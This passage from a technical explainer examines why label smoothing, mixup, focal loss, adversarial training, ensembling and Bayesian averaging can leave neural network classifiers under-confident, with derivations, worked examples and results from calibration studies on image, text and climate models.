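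In real networks, smoothing also makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the formula does not predict because it lowers all confidences but keeps their order. Xia and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and on street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing, and found that the separation got worse as smoothing increased. When they accepted only the most confident answers and allowed at most 1% of those to be wrong, they could accept almost no answers from the smoothed ImageNet networks.

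Their explanation starts from the extra downward push that smoothing gives the largest logit during training. This push is ε(η − 1/K), where η is now the true probability that the network's answer is right. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, it is 0.085 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and 0.02 for one with a 30% chance. Right answers therefore lose more confidence than wrong ones. If the network fitted all its data equally well, this would only produce the harmless compression in the table. Where it fits some inputs badly, mistakes can end up ranked above correct answers. In one street scene, a smoothed network labelled part of the pavement as road with very high confidence, while a network without smoothing made the same mistake with much lower confidence. A network can therefore be under-confident on average and still be highly confident in particular errors.

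### Mixup

Mixup, which *mixup* (2017) introduced, trains a network on blends of examples. It takes two examples at random, draws a number λ between 0 and 1, and mixes both the inputs and the labels:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

If λ is 0.7, blending a photograph of a cat with one of a dog gives an image whose pixel values are 70% of the cat's plus 30% of the dog's, and the target is 70% cat and 30% dog. A setting α controls how λ varies. When α is small, most blends come almost entirely from one image. When α is 1, all values of λ are equally likely, and when α is large, most blends are close to half and half.

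Networks trained on blends see few pure photographs and learn smooth functions, so some of the low confidence that was correct for blends carries over to ordinary photographs. In principle, a network could avoid this by inferring the mixing ratio from each image, and would then still give a pure photograph 100%. Thulasidasan and colleagues point to a second problem at large α, where a blend can happen to resemble a real example but have a softened label. The network then learns to give low confidence to images that it should classify with high confidence.

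Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, make the softening precise. They prove that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on examples whose inputs and labels have both moved towards the average of the dataset, with random noise added:

x′_i = x̄ + θ(x_i − x̄)

y′_i = ȳ + θ(y_i − ȳ)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average input and label, and θ is the average weight of the heavier example in a blend. With α = 1, θ is 0.75, so for ten equally common classes the target for the labelled class is 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775, the same as under label smoothing with ε = 0.25. With α = 0.2, θ is about 0.90, which corresponds to ε = 0.1.

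Mixup resembles label smoothing, but it also moves the training images towards their average. Test images are not moved, so they differ systematically from the training images, and the network's confidence on them need not be 77.5%. Carratino and colleagues found that applying the same transformation to the test data improved both accuracy and calibration.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on several image datasets and found that it generally improved calibration. The best settings of α were between 0.2 and 0.4. Above that range, ECE rose again because the networks became under-confident. A metric that counts only over-confidence kept improving as α increased, so tuning mixup by that metric would have led to too high an α. When the researchers blended images but kept only the label of the nearer one, the calibration benefit disappeared, which shows that the benefit depends on softening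 the labels too.

A year later, Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, reported that mixup made calibration worse on four of five datasets. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Birds and Cars require the network to identify species and car models. The figures are averages over several networks:

| Dataset | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup | Error rate with mixup |
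|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11.57% | 3.71% | 19.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41% | 4.35% | 3.99% |
| SVHN | 1.90% | 5.00% | 3.59% |
| Birds | 2.39% | 14.22% | 20.37% |
| Cars | 2.06% | 18.13% | 13.33% |

ECE does not distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence, but the error rate limits how much of it can be over-confidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the over-confident part of ECE cannot exceed the error rate. On Cars, at least 4.8 of the 18.1 points must therefore be under-confidence. The true share is probably much larger, because over-confidence would reach its limit only if confidence were 100% in every bin that contains an error. By the same argument, some of the ECE on SVHN and CIFAR-10 must be under-confidence. On Birds, the error rate is larger than the ECE, so the miscalibration could be in either direction.

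On Birds and Cars, the networks that Maroñas and colleagues used had an ECE of only about 2% before mixup, so there was little over-confidence for mixup to remove. Mixup helped only on the one dataset that had a large calibration error to begin with. This explains why their results differ from the earlier ones better than their own suggestion, which is that they used deeper networks and these tend to be worse calibrated.

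Later work has mostly tried to apply mixup selectively. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) turns mixup off for classes on which the network is already under-confident. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists this method and the later RankMixup as attempts to improve calibration. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) gives a geometric explanation, in which mixup arranges the network's last-layer activations so that confidence falls and more activations cross into the wrong class. However, falling accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because in experiments by Maroñas and colleagues mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 while cutting ECE by two thirds.

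### Focal loss

Focal loss changes the loss function and leaves the labels alone. Its inventors designed it for finding objects in images, where easy background examples vastly outnumber the objects. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the label:

focal loss = −(1 − q_y)^γ × log q_y

When γ is zero, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When γ is 2, the loss on an example is a quarter of its cross-entropy if the network gives the correct label a probability of 50%, and a hundredth if it gives 90%. Becoming more confident about examples the network already gets right therefore reduces the loss only slightly.

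Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the probabilities that minimise focal loss still rank the classes correctly, so a network that reached this minimum would classify as accurately as possible. They also proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero, which means that these probabilities generally differ from the true ones.

The relation between the two comes from minimising the average loss for one input, Σ η_i × [−(1 − q_i)^γ log q_i], under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one class to another must leave the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to q_i must be the same for every class. That derivative is −η_i φ(q_i) / q_i, where:

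φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) × v log v

Since η_i φ(q_i) / q_i is the same for all classes, the true probabilities follow from the network's:

η_i = [q_i / φ(q_i)] / Σ_j [q_j / φ(q_j)]

Suppose a two-class network trained with γ = 2 gives its answer 80%. Then φ(0.8) is 0.111 and φ(0.2) is 1.155, so the two ratios are 0.8 / 0.111 = 7.18 and 0.2 / 1.155 = 0.173. Dividing the first by their sum gives 0.976. If the network has reached the ideal solution, an answer at 80% confidence is right 97.6% of the time. Other levels of confidence have similarly large gaps:

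| Confidence with γ = 2 | True probability |
|---|---|
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 80% | 97.6% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

In this two-class case, a single temperature of about 0.37 reproduces the whole table almost exactly, but one temperature does not work this well on every problem. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with three classes and known true probabilities. Temperature scaling brought the focal-loss networks' outputs closer to the true probabilities but left a large gap, while the recovery formula removed nearly all of it. The formula never changes the network's answer, and it needs no extra data because γ is already known.

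The shape of φ also determines whether the error is under-confidence or over-confidence. The function equals 1 when v is 0, rises to a peak, then falls back through 1 and reaches 0 when v is 1. The recovery formula divides each probability by φ, so it raises the top probability when φ is smaller for the top class than for the others. This always happens when the top probability is above the point where φ falls back through 1, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved is below 0.5 for every γ. The ideal solution is therefore under-confident whenever its top probability is between 50% and 100%, exclusive. With two classes, this includes every input except those with an even split or complete certainty.

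With many classes, the top probability can lie to the left of the peak, where φ is larger for the top class than for the rest and the ideal solution is over-confident. For γ = 2, φ peaks at about 0.10 and falls back to 1 at about 0.30. If a network with 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 10% and divides the remainder evenly, the true probability of that class is about 8.4%. Between 10% and 30%, the direction of the error depends on the other probabilities. Focal loss can therefore produce both errors, but under-confidence is much larger and far more common in practice, since most classifiers give their top class more than 30%.

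These theorems describe the ideal solution for each input, which a trained network may not reach. Charoenphakdee and colleagues applied the recovery formula to a 110-layer ResNet. The formula greatly improved calibration on SVHN but worsened it on CIFAR-10, which has a smaller training set. They attribute the difference to overfitting, which had already raised the CIFAR-10 network's confidence. Correcting for the full effect of focal loss then raised that confidence too far.

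### Adversarial training

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training defends against this by adding such images, with their correct labels, to the training data. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks, most of them trained this way, with ordinary networks of the same designs. The robust networks were consistently less over-confident, even on unaltered images.

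However, the study defines over-confidence as average confidence on wrong answers, which by itself does not show whether a network is over- or under-confident overall. Robust training also usually lowers accuracy, which makes the comparison harder. For one design on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 95.3% with ordinary training and 84.9% with one form of adversarial training. If mean confidence fell from 99% to 90%, the robust network would be less confident but still over-confident by about 5 points. If it fell to 75%, the network would be under-confident by about 10 points.

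The published ECE values do not show whether the networks are over-confident or under-confident either. The average for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks is 0.67, although most of them are right about 88% to 95% of the time. By the usual definition, an ECE that large would mean they are extremely under-confident, but the study's plots show high confidence. Grabinski and colleagues say that the robust networks are not always better calibrated on unaltered images.

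Four CIFAR-10 networks with unusually low confidence have been described as under-confident in their correct answers. They cover two designs, each with a robust version, trained adversarially, and an ordinary version. One design normalises the features and weights that produce the logits, and the other is an ensemble of three networks. Since the low confidence appears with and without adversarial training, the designs are a more likely cause than the training.

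Adversarial training could plausibly cause under-confidence in the same way as mixup. The network trains on images altered to be as hard as possible, and low confidence that is right for those images may carry over to easier ones. But the comparison of 71 networks establishes only that their confidence is lower, not that it is too low. Showing that would require each network's mean confidence and accuracy on the same images.

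### How overfitting decides the sign

Whether these methods leave a network under-confident depends on how much over-confidence they have to offset. Suppose a network trained with ε = 0.1 on ten classes fits its training data perfectly and gives every answer 91% confidence, including on new images. If it is right on 80% of new images, it is over-confident by 11 points. At 91% accuracy it is calibrated on average, and at 97% it is under-confident by 6 points. Confidence varies more in real networks, but the same training target can produce either error.

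*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proved that mixup can either lower or raise calibration error in a simple two-class model. Each class is a cloud of points in p dimensions, and the two clouds have opposite centres, θ* and −θ*. The classifier estimates θ* by averaging n examples, after reversing the sign of those from the second class. Its confidence grows with the length of that estimate. A suitable amount of mixup lowers calibration error when p is comparable to n, but any fixed amount raises it when p is small enough relative to n.

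The model is simple enough to calculate the size of the effect. Random errors in the p coordinates make the estimate too long on average, so the classifier is over-confident. If the centres are as far from zero as the typical spread of the points in each direction, the calibration slope is approximately 1 / (1 + p/n). Mixup with α = 1 shortens the estimate to two thirds of its length, which multiplies the slope by 1.5:

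| Parameters per example (p/n) | Slope without mixup | Slope with mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A slope below 1 means over-confidence and a slope above 1 means under-confidence. Mixup makes the already calibrated classifier in the first row under-confident. It helps in the last two rows, although it removes only part of the over-confidence in the bottom one. Deep networks are far more complicated, but Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trend on CIFAR-10, where mixup reduced ECE most in wider and deeper networks.

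Experiments with focal loss follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, Charoenphakdee and colleagues got the lowest ECE with γ = 0 for an 8-layer network, γ = 1 for a 20-layer network and γ = 2 for a 110-layer network. With only a tenth of the data, the best value for the 110-layer network rose to 3. Bigger networks and smaller datasets both increase overfitting, so they need a stronger push toward under-confidence. When they combined focal loss with label smoothing, a larger γ always made ECE worse, presumably because smoothing had already offset the over-confidence.

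Under-confidence from label smoothing and focal loss is a separate error from the over-confidence in these experiments and has a separate cause, although the two can cancel when combined in a single number. The over-confidence comes from the difference between training data and new data, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The under-confidence is part of the solution that minimises the loss, so no amount of data removes it. With label smoothing of ε = 0.1 and ten classes, a network trained on unlimited examples would still give only 91% confidence to an answer that is certain to be right. The case is weaker for mixup, since a sufficiently flexible network could learn to recognise unmixed images, and the evidence on adversarial training does not yet establish that it causes under-confidence.

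A label-smoothing ε or focal-loss γ tuned on one dataset can be wrong for another. If a team chooses the value that minimises ECE on a small dataset, then trains the same network on ten times as much data, the over-confidence will shrink but the setting will still lower confidence by the same amount. As a result, the network may become both more accurate and under-confident.

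## Why averaging models lowers confidence

Averaging the probabilities of several perfectly calibrated models usually gives an under-confident result. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks and averages their probabilities for each class. Researchers build ensembles because they are more accurate than single networks and, when those networks are over-confident, often better calibrated as well. The averaging itself lowers confidence, even if nothing in the training did.

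### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose two forecasters predict whether it will rain tomorrow, in a place where it rains on half of all days. Each reads a different instrument. Each instrument points to the right outcome 80% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. Both forecasters give 80% to the outcome their instrument indicates, so both are calibrated. A newspaper prints the average of their probabilities:

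| Days | Share of days | Average's confidence | Average's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters agree | 68% | 80% | 94.1% |
| Forecasters disagree | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| All days | 100% | 70.4% | 80% |

The two forecasters are both right on 64% of days and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 out of 68). The average gives only 80% on those days. Over all days, its confidence is 9.6 points too low, and the whole gap comes from the days when the forecasters agree.

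Suppose two forecasters read independent instruments and each gives a probability of 80%. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either reading alone, but an average can never exceed the higher of the two forecasts, so it stays at 80%. The correct calculation here is to multiply the odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so two independent readings give 16 to 1, or 94.1%. If both forecasters had read the same instrument, they would always agree and 80% would be correct. The networks in an ensemble are between these two cases. They usually learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, so only some of their errors coincide.

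Adding a third forecaster with another independent instrument widens the gap. The averaged forecast's mean confidence stays at 70.4%, but its accuracy rises to 89.6%, so it is under-confident by 19.2 points.

### How disagreement lowers confidence

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, calculated the size of this effect for two-class problems. They define a deviation-from-calibration score:

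DC = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of an event, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over all cases. The first term is the squared error of the forecast, and the second is the squared error we would expect if its probabilities were correct. The two are equal on average for a calibrated forecaster, so the score is zero. A negative score means the forecasts are more accurate than their probabilities imply, so the forecaster is under-confident.

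If c is the confidence in the chosen answer and a is 1 when that answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the score also equals E[(c − a)(2c − 1)]. It is therefore a signed gap between confidence and correctness that gives more weight to confident answers, and over-confidence on some answers can cancel under-confidence on others in this score too.

To see what averaging does to the score, multiply out the brackets. Since y² equals y, this gives:

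DC = E[y − p − 2yp + 2p²]

If p is an average of several members' predictions, the first three terms are simply the averages of the members' own terms. The last term is smaller, because the square of an average is less than the average of the squares. The difference between those two is the variance V of the members' predictions for that case, so:

DC of the average = average DC of the members − 2E[V]

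In the rain example, the predictions are 0.8 and 0.2 on 32% of days, so their variance on those days is 0.09. The score of the average is therefore 0 − 2 × 0.32 × 0.09 = −0.058.

The factor of 2 arises because disagreement reduces the average's squared error by E[V] and raises the error implied by its probabilities by the same amount. By this measure, an ensemble of calibrated networks therefore cannot improve on its members without becoming under-confident.

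The formula also predicts how the effect grows with ensemble size. If every pair of members disagrees equally, E[V] is proportional to 1 − 1/M for M members, so two members produce half the drop of an unlimited ensemble, four produce 75% and fifteen produce 93%. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Rahaman and Thiery, ECE rose in almost this pattern, from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen.

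*Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) extends the derivation to networks that predict a number and a variance around it. For these networks too, the score falls by twice the variance of the members' predictions. Yang and Yee trained ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks to predict the aerodynamic forces on a missile. Larger ensembles were more under-confident, in that their intervals contained more of the true values than they should have, although their predictions were hardly more accurate.

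### Theorems on pooled forecasts

Statisticians call a weighted average of probability forecasts a linear pool, and they knew about this problem before deep ensembles existed. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that a linear pool of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated whenever at least two of them carry weight. For two outcomes, the score above gives a short proof. Calibrated members have a score of zero, so if they ever disagree, their average has a negative score, which is impossible for a calibrated forecast. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) traces related results to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera in 1995 and to Hora in 2004.

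Wu and Gales (2021) showed in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that, for any number of classes, an ensemble's mean confidence cannot exceed the average of its members' mean confidences. The ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members give to the ensemble's answer, and no member gives that answer a higher probability than it gives its own. So if each member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, the ensemble's mean confidence cannot exceed the members' average accuracy.

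The confidence of an ensemble of calibrated members can therefore match its accuracy only if the ensemble is no more accurate than its members are on average. If the members are 80% accurate and the ensemble is 85% accurate, the ensemble is under-confident by at least 5 points.

The bound assumes only that each member's overall signed gap is zero, which is a weak assumption. A version for each confidence level requires the much stronger assumption that all members assign the same inputs to the same level. This is rarely true, and Wu and Gales say that the question in their title still has no final theoretical answer. They also show that averaging preserves one weak kind of calibration. If every member's mean probability for each class matches how often that class occurs, so does the ensemble's. In the rain example, the newspaper's average probability of rain is 50%, which matches how often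 it rains, even though its individual forecasts are too close to 50%.

### When averaging helps

Averaging improves calibration when the members are over-confident enough to absorb the drop. The bookkeeping is exact:

ensemble's signed gap = members' average signed gap − gain in accuracy − loss of mean confidence

Rahaman and Thiery tested both cases on the full CIFAR-100 training set, without mixup:

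| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks as trained | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Ensemble of those networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% |

The single networks were over-confident as trained, and averaging them reduced ECE. When the networks were calibrated first, averaging raised ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. According to the study, early work on deep ensembles almost always averaged over-confident networks, which led to the belief that ensembles are inherently well calibrated.

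Even where averaging appeared to improve calibration, the ensemble was partly under-confident. The networks' average signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) was at most +9.8 points, since it cannot exceed their ECE. Averaging added 7.6 points of accuracy without adding confidence, so the ensemble's signed gap was at most +2.2 points. With an ECE of 5.9%, at least 1.8 points of the ensemble's error must be under-confidence. If the error had the same direction in every bin, the ensemble was under-confident by 5.9 points. Averaging probably changed the networks' over-confidence into under-confidence.

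Averaging is also useful because it lowers confidence most where the networks disagree most. This tends to be on unfamiliar inputs, where single networks are most likely to be over-confident.

### Ensembles of networks trained with mixup

Mixup already lowers confidence, and averaging networks trained with it lowers confidence further. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Without mixup, a single network had an ECE of 20.7%. Mixup reduced this to 7.0%, but averaging 30 networks trained with mixup raised it to 13.9%, even though accuracy rose from 66.5% to 70.7%.

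They found the same with two cheaper ways of averaging. SWAG samples several sets of weights near those that a network reached late in training. MC-dropout runs one network many times, each time with different neurons switched off at random. They trained both with mixup on the full datasets and compared twenty individual models with their average:

| Dataset and method | ECE of single models | ECE of their average |
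|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SWAG | 3.17% | 4.36% |
| CIFAR-10, MC-dropout | 6.55% | 7.59% |
| CIFAR-100, SWAG | 3.34% | 5.49% |
| CIFAR-100, MC-dropout | 4.92% | 9.05% |

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* compared ensembles of four networks trained with and without mixup. On CIFAR-100, mixup raised accuracy from 82.7% to 83.9%, but it also raised ECE from 2.1% to 9.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised ECE from 0.8% to 6.2%. Over-confidence can contribute no more to ECE than the error rate, which was 2.9% for the CIFAR-10 ensemble with mixup, so most of that ensemble's ECE came from under-confidence.

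According to the study, mixup conflates two kinds of uncertainty. Training on soft labels makes a network predict as if the data were ambiguous, although the images in these benchmarks mostly are not. In a single network, this happens to offset over-confidence. In an ensemble, disagreement among the members already lowers confidence, so soft labels lower it too far. Strong label smoothing had the same effect on ensembles.

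As a further check, the researchers used AugMix, which distorts images without changing their labels. It slightly lowered the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10, as the explanation predicts, but raised it from 2.1% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100, so soft labels may not be the only problem.

Turning mixup off for classes that already seem under-confident reduced the CIFAR-100 ensemble's ECE from 9.4% to 5.2%, still well above the 2.1% without mixup. The method identifies these classes by grouping cases by true label, which is unreliable.

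On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, networks tend to be over-confident, so lowering their confidence can help. Mixup lowered the CIFAR-100 ensemble's ECE on such images from 13.8% to 8.9%. But corruption does not always make networks over-confident enough for this to help. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with strong mixup on only 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, these networks had an ECE of 6.6% individually and 15.1% as an ensemble.

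### El Niño forecasts

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, found under-confidence in ensembles whose members were well calibrated without any correction. They trained networks on climate simulations to forecast El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. Each network predicted which of four phases the ocean would be in, from one to 24 months ahead. They built three ensembles of 100 networks, each trained on a different number of years of simulated climate.

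Averaged over all forecast horizons, each ensemble was more accurate than every one of its 100 members but had a worse ECE than almost all of them. The ensembles were still fairly well calibrated, but they were consistently under-confident. Under-confidence was greatest for forecasts a few months ahead, which are also the most accurate. For some of these short-range forecasts, the best single network had a better Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) than the ensemble.

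One possible cause was that each network had learned all 24 horizons at once, so the noisier long-range forecasts could have interfered with the short-range ones. McAfee and Barnes therefore trained separate networks for four of the horizons. The ensembles were still under-confident, although each now had a better Brier score than all its members.

The study also shows why averaging is worth keeping. The networks were less accurate when they made forecasts for a warmer future climate, but their individual predictions for more than about ten months ahead became slightly more certain. The networks also disagreed more at all horizons, so averaging their predictions added uncertainty that the individual predictions lacked.

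More training data reduced the disagreement between members, so under-confidence from averaging should shrink as the training set grows, unlike under-confidence from label smoothing. Averaging is still a separate cause, because it can make an ensemble under-confident even when every member is calibrated. It cannot make an ensemble of calibrated members over-confident on average.

### Calibrating after pooling

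Since calibrated members give an under-confident ensemble, the correction has to be applied to the ensemble's own output. Rahaman and Thiery's method, pool-then-calibrate, averages the networks' probabilities and then applies one temperature, fitted on held-out data, to the result. In all their experiments the best temperature was below 1, which raises confidence. On the 1,000-image CIFAR-10 task, 50 held-out images were enough to reduce the ensemble's ECE from 13.9% to about 3.3%.

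In the rain example, a temperature of 0.5 corrects the average exactly, turning 80% into 94.1% and leaving 50% unchanged. With three forecasters, the correct temperature is 0.33 when all agree and 0.29 when one dissents, so a single value is nearly correct for both cases.

The order of the two steps matters less than what the temperature is fitted to. Rahaman and Thiery also scaled every network by one shared temperature before averaging, choosing the temperature that gave the best ensemble. This worked about as well as scaling after averaging, and it left the individual networks slightly over-confident. Members that disagree have to be over-confident for their average's score to be zero, because the formula gives zero only when the members' average score equals 2E[V].

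Wu and Gales compared scaling before and after averaging on CIFAR-100 and found only modest differences. For an ensemble of LeNets, the ECE was 2.19% with scaling after averaging and 3.24% with scaling before. For an ensemble of Wide ResNets, a more modern design, the figures were 1.82% and 1.88%. Another advantage of scaling afterwards is that it never changes the ensemble's answer, whereas scaling beforehand can. However, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that scaling beforehand makes it possible to check the members individually.

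Ranjan and Gneiting had already proposed recalibrating after pooling, with a flexible curve that maps the average probability to a corrected one. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that this method is still less widely used than the plain average, even among forecasters.

Another option is to average logits instead of probabilities. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares the two methods for networks that label every pixel of an image. If one network gives a class a very low probability, averaging logits also gives that class a low probability. If one network gives an answer 99% and another gives it 50%, averaging probabilities yields 74.5% and averaging logits yields 90.9%. But two networks that both give 80% still yield 80%, so averaging logits does not solve the problem in the rain example.

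### Bayesian averaging and clean labels

Bayesian methods average over models by design, whereas ordinary training looks for a single good set of weights. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. It then averages the predictions from all sets of weights, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it by sampling.

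If the prior and the model of the data are right, the exact average is the best possible prediction. This is consistent with the theorem on linear pools because the sampled networks are not individually calibrated. Each one predicts as if its weights were certainly correct. Suppose ten equally plausible networks each assign 100% probability to one class, eight to "cat" and two to "dog". Each network is over-confident, but their average of 80% for "cat" can be exactly right.

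Researchers found that the standard posterior often predicts worse than a "cold" one, which raises the posterior probability of each set of weights to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and so concentrates on the weights that fit best. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which acts on a finished network's outputs. Rahaman and Thiery suggested that cold posteriors help because they offset the confidence lost in averaging, as temperatures below 1 did in their experiments.

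*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) gave a different explanation. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 have carefully checked labels, so a second person would almost always give a training image the same label. Common priors imply that the second label would differ much more often. The network therefore treats some of the evidence in the labels as noise, and a lower temperature corrects this.

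They demonstrated this on an artificial regression problem with a known amount of noise. The best temperature was below 1 when the model assumed ten times too much noise, above 1 when it assumed ten times too little, and exactly 1 when it assumed the right amount. Unlike averaging, a wrong assumption about noise can therefore cause either under-confidence or over-confidence.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, showed how extreme the doubt could be. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, a model considers every possible list of class probabilities equally plausible. After seeing one label, its average probability for that label is:

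2 / (C + 1)

where C is the number of classes. With 100 classes this is about 2%, for an image whose label the model has already seen. A cold posterior has the same effect as counting the label 1/T times, which gives (1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T). At T = 0.01, it is as if 100 people had agreed on the label, and the probability rises to about 50%.

Real networks do not start from this prior. Their weights link the predictions for different images, so their confidence can be lower or much higher than the formula suggests. Kapoor and colleagues also report evidence that the standard model of the labels cannot explain the effect on its own. Where earlier researchers had found that cold posteriors worked better, a more accurate sampling method showed no such advantage without data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). This also counts against averaging as the main explanation, since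 the predictions were still averaged.

They argue that data augmentation, as usually combined with Bayesian sampling, makes each label count for less and so causes under-confidence. When they built the belief that labels are reliable directly into the model, the model matched or exceeded the performance of cold posteriors without changing the temperature. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) nearly matched the performance of cold posteriors by putting the same belief into the prior. Both results suggest that cold posteriors mainly compensate for a wrong assumption about label noise, although other researchers argue that the effect has several causes.

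Ordinary ensembles largely avoid this problem. Adlam and colleagues point out that each member fits the training labels almost perfectly, so the members are confident near the training data and disagree mainly elsewhere. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether making each member Bayesian would improve an ensemble. Ordinary ensembles that were large enough consistently did better on data like the training data, while the Bayesian ensembles did better on unfamiliar data, where extra doubt is more often justified.

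## Image and graph networks that are under-confident as trained

Researchers can switch label smoothing, mixup and averaging on or off to see how each affects confidence. Most people who use an image classifier instead download a network that someone else trained, often with several of these methods at once, and use its probabilities unadjusted. Surveys of these ready-made networks have found that many are under-confident. Researchers have found the same error in graph networks, which classify the items in a linked collection, such as papers connected by citations.

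### Thirteen networks on ImageNet

Ao and colleagues downloaded thirteen trained image networks and tested them on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. Nine had a negative weighted miscalibration score, which is meant to indicate under-confidence. The other four were three older convolutional networks (ResNet34, DenseNet121 and VGG16) and ViT, the original vision transformer. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across an image, while vision transformers cut the image into patches and learn how to combine information from them.

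The earlier calculation for ConvNeXt gave a signed gap close to zero, although its weighted score was negative. The same calculation gives these signed gaps for four of the other networks:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 83.3% | 2.2% | +1.8 points |
| DeiT | 81.3% | 6.4% | −6.4 points |
| Swin | 84.4% | 8.7% | −8.6 points |
| ConvMixer | 79.3% | 17.4% | −16.4 points |

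For DeiT and Swin, the gap is about as large as the ECE, so almost all of their calibration error is under-confidence. ConvMixer was right 79% of the time with a mean confidence of about 63%. BEiT, CoaT, CrossViT and EfficientNet had scores close to DeiT's or further below zero, so they are very probably under-confident too. CaiT's score was nearer to zero, so it is less certain to be under-confident. A cautious count is therefore seven under-confident networks out of thirteen.

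Ao and colleagues also tested eight text classifiers, all versions of the language network BERT, on judging the sentiment or emotion of short texts. They write that most of their transformer and BERT-based models are under-confident, but their table shows positive scores for seven of the eight text models. The exception is BERT itself on a set of tweets labelled by emotion. Since BERT is a transformer, the transformer design alone does not make a network under-confident.

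It is not necessary either, because EfficientNet and ConvMixer, which had the two lowest scores of the thirteen, are both built from convolutions. Training is a more likely explanation. The researchers trained ResNet34, DenseNet121 and VGG16 themselves on three smaller image sets, using a standard optimiser and weight decay. All nine resulting networks were over-confident, and the three trained on CIFAR-10 were over-confident on every class. DeiT's designers, by contrast, used both label smoothing and mixup.

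Another of their comparisons keeps the design fixed. They took versions of ResNet-50 that another team had trained in different ways on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet:

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.8% | 3.8% | +6.4 |
| Label smoothing | 65.5% | 3.1% | −5.1 |
| Focal loss | 63.2% | 3.1% | −5.4 |

The ECE hardly changed, but the sign of the score reversed. On CIFAR-10, focal loss also reversed the sign, while label smoothing only reduced the over-confidence. These scores have the weakness already described, and their scale differs between datasets. Still, the pattern matches what the theory of these losses predicts and shows that the same design can be either over-confident or under-confident.

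### More accurate but worse calibrated

Hekler and colleagues compared six trained networks, which they grouped into an older generation (ResNet, ViT and Swin) and a newer one (BEiT, EVA and ConvNeXt). They tested all six on 90% of ImageNet's validation images and kept the rest for fitting corrections. They measured ECE with 15 bins, each containing the same number of answers.

The newer networks were more accurate but had larger calibration errors. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Reliability diagrams, including those with 25 or 50 bins, showed that the newer networks were under-confident. If ConvNeXt was under-confident in every bin, its mean confidence was 76.8%, which corresponds to about 23 errors per 100 images, but it made only about 14.

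The result goes against *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which found in 2021 that the best networks of the time were more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones.

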